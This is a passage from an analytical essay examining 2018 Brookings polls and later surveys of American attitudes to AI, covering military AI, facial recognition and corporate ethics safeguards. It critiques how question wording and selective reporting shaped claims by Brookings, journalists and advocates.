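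The last use was the least popular in all nine countries, though its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. The American average of 4.31 was slightly favourable, which seems hard to reconcile with Americans' average of 6.05 out of 7 for agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Calling the weapon a "defense system" may explain part of this, and the researchers expected an offensive weapon to meet more resistance. For each use, about a fifth of Americans gave no rating.

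Across the nine countries, the best predictor of support for military AI was believing that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for a more favourable view of military force. People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may think their country needs a dangerous technology because its adversaries will have it, which is the reasoning behind the adversary question. These people may also simply see AI as important, the researchers add, and they cannot separate the two explanations with their data.

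Two American polls from early 2026 also found strong support for human control. In the ITIF survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with Democrats and Republicans both at 81%. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted research without deployment and 13% opposed even research. The Brookings question used the word "developed", so people who wanted research without deployment had no obvious answer.

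Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults similar questions in March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, but 29% agreed that AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life. These figures add up to 104%, so at least 4% agreed with both statements. Those respondents may have had rare exceptions in mind, or they may have tended to agree with any statement they were shown.

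Both polls took place during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) explains that the Pentagon barred Anthropic's model after the company refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The publicity could have affected the answers, although 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

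### Which country leads in AI

In its May 2018 poll, Brookings asked which country led in AI and which would lead in ten years, showing the countries in random order.

| Answer | Leader in 2018 | Leader in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | 21% |
| China | 15% | 20% |
| Japan | 19% | 14% |
| Russia | 4% | 4% |
| South Korea | 4% | 3% |
| Europe | 2% | 3% |
| Don't know | 35% | 35% |

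The gaps between first and second place are small enough to be due to chance. Respondents expected China to gain on Japan, but the share naming the United States did not change. This fits poorly with Brookings' headline about "concern" that the United States would fall behind, and Brookings didn't ask respondents whether they were concerned.

Zhang and Dafoe instead asked each person to rate either the United States or China, chosen at random, against other industrialised countries. For AI research and development, 10% called the United States the best in the world and 36% called it above average. For China, the figures were 7% and 45%. In total, 52% rated China above average or better, compared with 46% for the United States.

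Brookings asked people to pick a single leader, and 21% chose the United States while 20% chose China. The Center for the Governance of AI cited the poll as a similar finding that Americans expected China to draw level within ten years. But the result shows that opinion was divided, and few of those people may have expected a tie.

Many respondents were probably guessing which country led in AI. More of Brookings' respondents named Japan than China as the current leader, possibly because they associated Japan with robots and electronics. The centre wrote that the United States and China led the world by almost any measure of total output. At a major AI conference in 2017, for example, 34% of presenters worked at American institutions and 23% at Chinese ones.

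## How were the results reported and used in policy arguments?

Brookings put a finding from each poll in the headline, and in two of the headlines it overstated the answers. One was the May headline about "concern U.S. will fall behind China", but Brookings had not asked respondents whether they were concerned about this.

In a June post, Brookings announced that 52% believe robots will perform most human activities in 30 years. Only 19% of respondents had called this very likely, and the other 33% had chosen "somewhat likely", which is much weaker than believing it will happen. The question was also about what robots *can* do by then, and a person may expect robots to be able to teach or cook without expecting people to let them. Later in the post, Brookings described the question as being about whether robots would "take over most human activities". The Washington Examiner shortened that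 in its headline to "52% say robots will take over in 30 years".

The September headline was accurate but selective. Of the four places in its facial recognition poll, Brookings chose shops, where opinion was most negative.

The August post now has a carefully worded headline about "divided views" on AI for warfare. West's footnotes from that September give the headline as 62% believing AI should be guided by human values, so Brookings may have changed it. When Brookings asked how important such guidance was, 47% said very important, 15% somewhat important and 21% unimportant, while 17% did not know. The question didn't specify which values, so people with opposing values could all have called their own important. More people chose "very unimportant" (15%) than "somewhat unimportant" (6%), perhaps because "very unimportant" was the first answer on the published list.

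### How journalists, campaigners and researchers used the polls

Bloomberg covered the May poll under the headline *Americans Are More Worried That AI Will Hurt Jobs Than Help Them*. Chandra (2018) wrote that opinion was "heavily tilted against AI" and reported that 38% expected fewer jobs and 12% expected more. The article left out the other half of the sample, who expected no effect or did not know. Chandra also repeated the "concern" about China and compared the shares that named the United States and China as the leader, but omitted Japan, which came second.

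The Rhode Island news site GoLocalProv gave a fuller account of the same poll in *Brookings survey finds concern about AI impact on jobs*, which quoted West's results for jobs and privacy, including the shares of respondents who answered "don't know".

C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported the share of respondents who answered "don't know" to both warfare questions and to the question of who should decide on AI. It also noted, unusually, that the August sample had too many men and older people. Its writer, Kelsey Atherton, wrote that companies selling AI weapons "could mitigate some qualms" by presenting a weapon as one of many under development in many countries. Atherton thought this would work only up to a point, because most respondents also wanted human values, ethicists and ethics codes to guide AI.

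Brookings had asked about adversaries rather than "many nations", and about AI for warfare in general rather than any company's product. The advice is still plausible, given what DiGiuseppe and colleagues found about news of allies' weapons.

The ACLU of Massachusetts (2018), a civil liberties group, used the September poll to argue for regulating facial recognition. It reported that nearly 70% of respondents supported regulation and that half wanted limits on police use. The first figure comes from the question that did not offer "not at all" as an answer. The group also wrote that the technology did not have majority support in any of the four places. That is true, but it did not face majority opposition in any of them either. The group gave percentages for shops and airports but not for schools, where supporters outnumbered opponents. It also left out the share of respondents who answered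 "don't know", which ranged from 21% to 25% across the four places.

The group concluded from these results that organisations pressing Amazon and others to stop selling the technology to government agencies reflected most people's views. But Brookings did not ask about a halt to sales, and people can want limits on police use without wanting to deny the police access.

Zhang and Dafoe cited two poll results in support of their own. They gave the share of respondents who answered "don't know" for the question of who should decide how AI is designed, but not for the question of whether China would catch up.

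### West's argument about military AI

West himself made the most ambitious use of the August poll. On 13 September 2018, about three weeks after the poll closed, Brookings published his paper *The role of corporations in addressing AI's ethical dilemmas*. It covers military uses of AI, law and border enforcement, government surveillance, racial bias, and China's social credit systems, which score citizens on their behaviour. West argued that the same software can serve good or bad ends, so companies have to judge particular uses as well as the technology.

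West began his discussion of military uses with a disagreement among companies. Google had promised not to build AI for weapons, while Palantir had won at least $1.2 billion in federal contracts since 2009, and its products were popular with defence, intelligence and police agencies. He wrote that, according to many commentators, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were not holding back, and concluded that the United States had to be careful "not to engage in unilateral disarmament". He then wrote, "The American public understands this point", and cited the survey question about adversaries as evidence.

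That question gives the claim limited support. Fewer than half of respondents said yes even when it mentioned adversaries, so most did not endorse the point West says the public understands. Many who said yes had also supported AI for warfare when adversaries weren't mentioned, and the net change between the two questions was only about one respondent in seven.

West also changed the question slightly when he wrote that respondents were "told that adversaries already are developing AI" for war. Brookings had asked what should happen *if* we know that they are, so a respondent could say yes while doubting that they are. West did report the undecided share for both questions, and he gave the age figure missing from the original post: 38% of people aged 18 to 34 said yes to the adversary question.

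### The six safeguards

West recommended six steps for companies. They should hire ethicists, who would report to the company's board every year, and publish an ethics code. An internal review board should consider new products and government contracts. Developers should keep audit trails that record the choices they made in building a system. West thought these records would matter most in court cases over harm. Companies should also train staff in ethics and give people harmed by AI a way to seek redress.

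He then cited the August poll as evidence of "strong public support". The table shows the original post's figures beside those in his paper. The one-point differences probably come from rounding.

| Safeguard | Yes | No | Don't know | Support in West's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to hire ethicists | 54% | 20% | 26% | 55% |
| Code of AI ethics | 67% | 12% | 21% | 67% |
| AI review board | 67% | 14% | 19% | 66% |
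| Audit trail of coding decisions | 62% | 14% | 24% | 62% |
| Ethics training for staff | 65% | 14% | 21% | 65% |
| Mediation when AI does harm | 66% | 13% | 21% | 67% |

The rows follow the order of the poll questions, which is also the order of West's recommendations. Much of the wording matches too. Brookings asked about a code "that lays out how various ethical issues will be handled", and West recommended one "that lays out how various issues will be handled". It looks as though West already had the list and used the poll to test it. That is a legitimate and sensible way to find out whether an idea is unpopular, but respondents could only approve or reject items from one person's list, with no rival proposals and no mention of costs.

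Those conditions favor acquiescence, and the similarity of the answers also suggests it. Support for the five safeguards other than ethicists varied by only five points, although a review board, a training course and a record of coding decisions are quite different things. In all five answers, many respondents may have been expressing the same opinion, that companies ought to behave ethically.

Acquiescence can't explain all of the support for the safeguards, though, because respondents on Google Surveys were willing to reject proposals they disliked. When Brookings asked the same respondents about AI for warfare a few questions later, with the same choice of answers, only 30% said yes. In Castro's poll on the same platform that December, more people disagreed than agreed with strict limits on facial recognition. The results suggest that few people objected to the safeguards, which is a weaker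 finding than "strong public support". Agreement in Castro's poll fell once the statement included a drawback, and support for the safeguards might also have fallen if Brookings had mentioned higher prices or slower products.

Of the six items, the one on ethicists had the least support and the most opposition. It was also the only one that asked whether companies should be "required" to act. The other five asked only whether companies or software designers "should" do something, which leaves open whether a law ought to make them. Some people may have opposed the ethicist item because they disliked the compulsion and others because they disliked the idea of paying ethicists, but the poll can't distinguish between these reasons.

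West also concluded that support for the safeguards "indicates people understand the ethical risks". Brookings hadn't tested anyone's understanding, and a person can favour an ethics code without knowing much about what it would cover. Other evidence from that summer suggests public understanding was patchy. When Zhang and Dafoe asked people which products use AI, most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations on Netflix and Amazon. The researchers acknowledged that some of these respondents were probably inattentive.

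Six weeks later, West (2018) repeated the six recommendations and the poll figures in *AI & Global Governance*, written for the United Nations University and this time addressing global corporations. He identified the respondents as American but offered no evidence about opinion elsewhere. He also wrote that 67% wanted "remediation procedures", when Brookings had asked about "mediation". Mediation helps two sides seek a settlement, while remediation means that the harm is put right. He added that people wanted companies to act with "a sense of urgency", which Brookings had not asked about.

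### West and Galston on self-regulation

The day after the paper came out, West discussed it on a panel at Brookings with his colleague William Galston and representatives of Google and Intel. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Preparing for the Ethical Dilemmas of the AI Era* (2018), West thought some problems, including discrimination and privacy, needed legislation. But he found it hard to imagine Congress passing any in the next couple of years, while companies could adopt his six measures very quickly.

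West used the polls to argue that companies should take public fears about AI seriously. He said the May survey had found "considerable fears" about jobs and privacy, and a worry that robots and AI would take over from humans. If companies ignored these fears and public concern spread too widely, he said, the result would be "very tough government regulation down the road".

The May results did show fears about jobs and privacy, but the surveys gave less evidence of worry about a takeover. In May only about a third called AI a threat to human beings, and in June most said they were unworried about robots. West also described tough regulation as something companies would want to avoid, without mentioning that far more of the May respondents favoured government regulation of AI than opposed it.

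Galston replied that self-regulation was necessary but not sufficient, mainly because of competition. A company that breaks a voluntary rule can gain an advantage over those that keep it, so sooner or later one will, and the others will feel pressure to follow. He said government needs "a club in the closet" to make breaking the rules less attractive. He also argued that some choices belong to the public because their effects add up. Each Uber ride may suit the passenger, but together the rides slow New York's traffic, and neither passengers nor Uber can decide for the city whether that is acceptable.

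Galston had set out the same position in a companion Brookings paper, *Why the government must help shape the future of AI*, where he called West's list "impressive". He reached a conclusion about adversaries much like West's, but did not draw on a poll. He wrote that if they rushed to deploy autonomous weapons, the United States might have no choice but to respond. He favoured defensive systems and wanted a human to remain in ultimate command.

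West agreed with Galston that government had to act on facial recognition and racial bias, and Galston conceded that West might be right about how slowly Congress would move. They differed over how much to expect from companies in the meantime. The August poll couldn't settle that, because people who supported review boards could have wanted companies to set them up voluntarily or a law requiring them.

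An exchange with the audience helped Galston's case. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University asked whether any company had been open about its actual decisions on AI without a lawsuit or scandal. West said no, but Charina Chou, Google's policy lead for emerging technologies, disagreed and pointed to Google's published guidelines for rating search results. Galston later called it "a fool's errand" to pretend that self-regulation could fully replace public judgment, and Chou said she completely agreed.

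West brought up the adversary question when a reporter asked about technology companies' reluctance to work with the Pentagon. Google's staff had objected that spring to Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. West described the 15-point rise as a change in support for "the development, the deployment" of AI for warfare. Brookings had asked only about development, and many people who would accept research might not accept use. He did not give the shares who were opposed or did not know. *Who should answer the ethical questions surrounding artificial intelligence?*, a Brookings blog post about the event, mentioned the rise without any percentages.

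The moderator, Chris Meserole, opened by disclosing that Brookings had received funding from Google and Intel. Nobody mentioned that Google had also donated the platform for the polls West was citing, although the posts said so and added that the questions and findings were "not influenced by any donation". One of the August questions asked whether companies should have an ethics code, which was directly relevant to Google because it had published its own AI principles in June.

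### West's later writing

West cited the September poll again in his 2019 Brookings paper *10 actions that will protect people from facial recognition software*, which argued for rules rather than a ban. This time he gave the favourable and unfavourable figures for all four places, including schools, but left out the "don't know" shares. He concluded that opinion depends on context. The poll supports that, but each question combined a place with a purpose, so the differences may arise because protecting students appeals to people more than preventing theft, wherever the cameras are.

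The figures appear under his proposal to restrict the sharing of facial images, a subject Brookings had not asked about. A parent could welcome cameras at a school and still object to the school sharing the images. The poll also asked about a government database of faces, which more people opposed than supported. That question would have been more relevant to his worries about "massive visual databases", but he didn't use it.

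The polls and the safeguards both reappeared in *Turning Point*, the 2020 book West wrote with John Allen, then president of Brookings. A review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a chapter that presents the 2018 surveys as evidence of a "techlash", a public backlash against technology. The results were more mixed, since most respondents were uncomfortable with robots and unwilling to ride in self-driving cars, but 41% were positive about AI and only 23% were "not very positive". Brookings had also asked each question only once, so the polls could not show whether discomfort was growing.

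The reviewer accepted that Americans were uneasy but doubted that the six safeguards would help. The reviewer questioned whether people would trust technology companies to appoint the right ethicists and board members, and whether executives would feel bound by their advice. Galston's objection was similar. Elsewhere in the book, West and Allen went beyond company measures and called for independent audits, formal assessments of AI's impact, and the return of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress until 1995.

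### Brookings' later work on public opinion

In 2019, Brookings published *Public opinion lessons for AI regulation* by Baobao Zhang, who had led the Oxford survey with Dafoe. Zhang cites none of the 2018 Brookings polls, relying instead on the Oxford survey and on polls by Pew, Morning Consult, Ipsos and others, some of which had repeated their questions. Morning Consult, for instance, found that opposition to facial recognition software rose by 16 points between 2018 and 2019.

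Zhang was less confident than West that public concern leads to regulation. Pew had found that 56% of adults trusted the police to use facial recognition, which Zhang thought would make a federal law difficult. Several bills were before Congress but none had advanced, so West's forecast was still correct a year later. But San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts had banned police use of the technology, which neither West nor Galston had discussed on the panel. On autonomous weapons, Zhang suggested that persuading AI researchers might be more effective than persuading the public, because researchers build the key components. Protests by Google's engineers had already led the company to give up Project Maven.

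A second paper for Brookings drew on far more evidence. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) reviewed recent surveys and introduced AI SHARE, a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies published between 2014 and 2023. They found more concern than optimism in the United States and Britain, wide support for regulation, and little trust in companies or governments to do it well. People also worried more about jobs in general than about their own. In 2023, 53% of American adults expected AI to increase unemployment, while in early 2025 only 31% were fairly or very worried that their own type of work would be automated.

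Comparing the Brookings jobs result with a later poll that asked a different question can create a false trend. In January 2023, 73% of American adults thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, almost the same share as when pollsters asked the same question in April 2015. Setting Brookings' 38% from 2018 beside that 73% would suggest that pessimism had nearly doubled in five years.

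Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI. They found that pollsters used different terms and time periods, seldom used tested questions and often did not share their data. They urged governments and research institutions to fund high-quality surveys that ask standard questions year after year. Brookings had not done this with its own polls. The series page lists nothing between West's manufacturing poll of July 2019 and August 2026, when three other researchers published a study of how people feel about creative work they think AI made.
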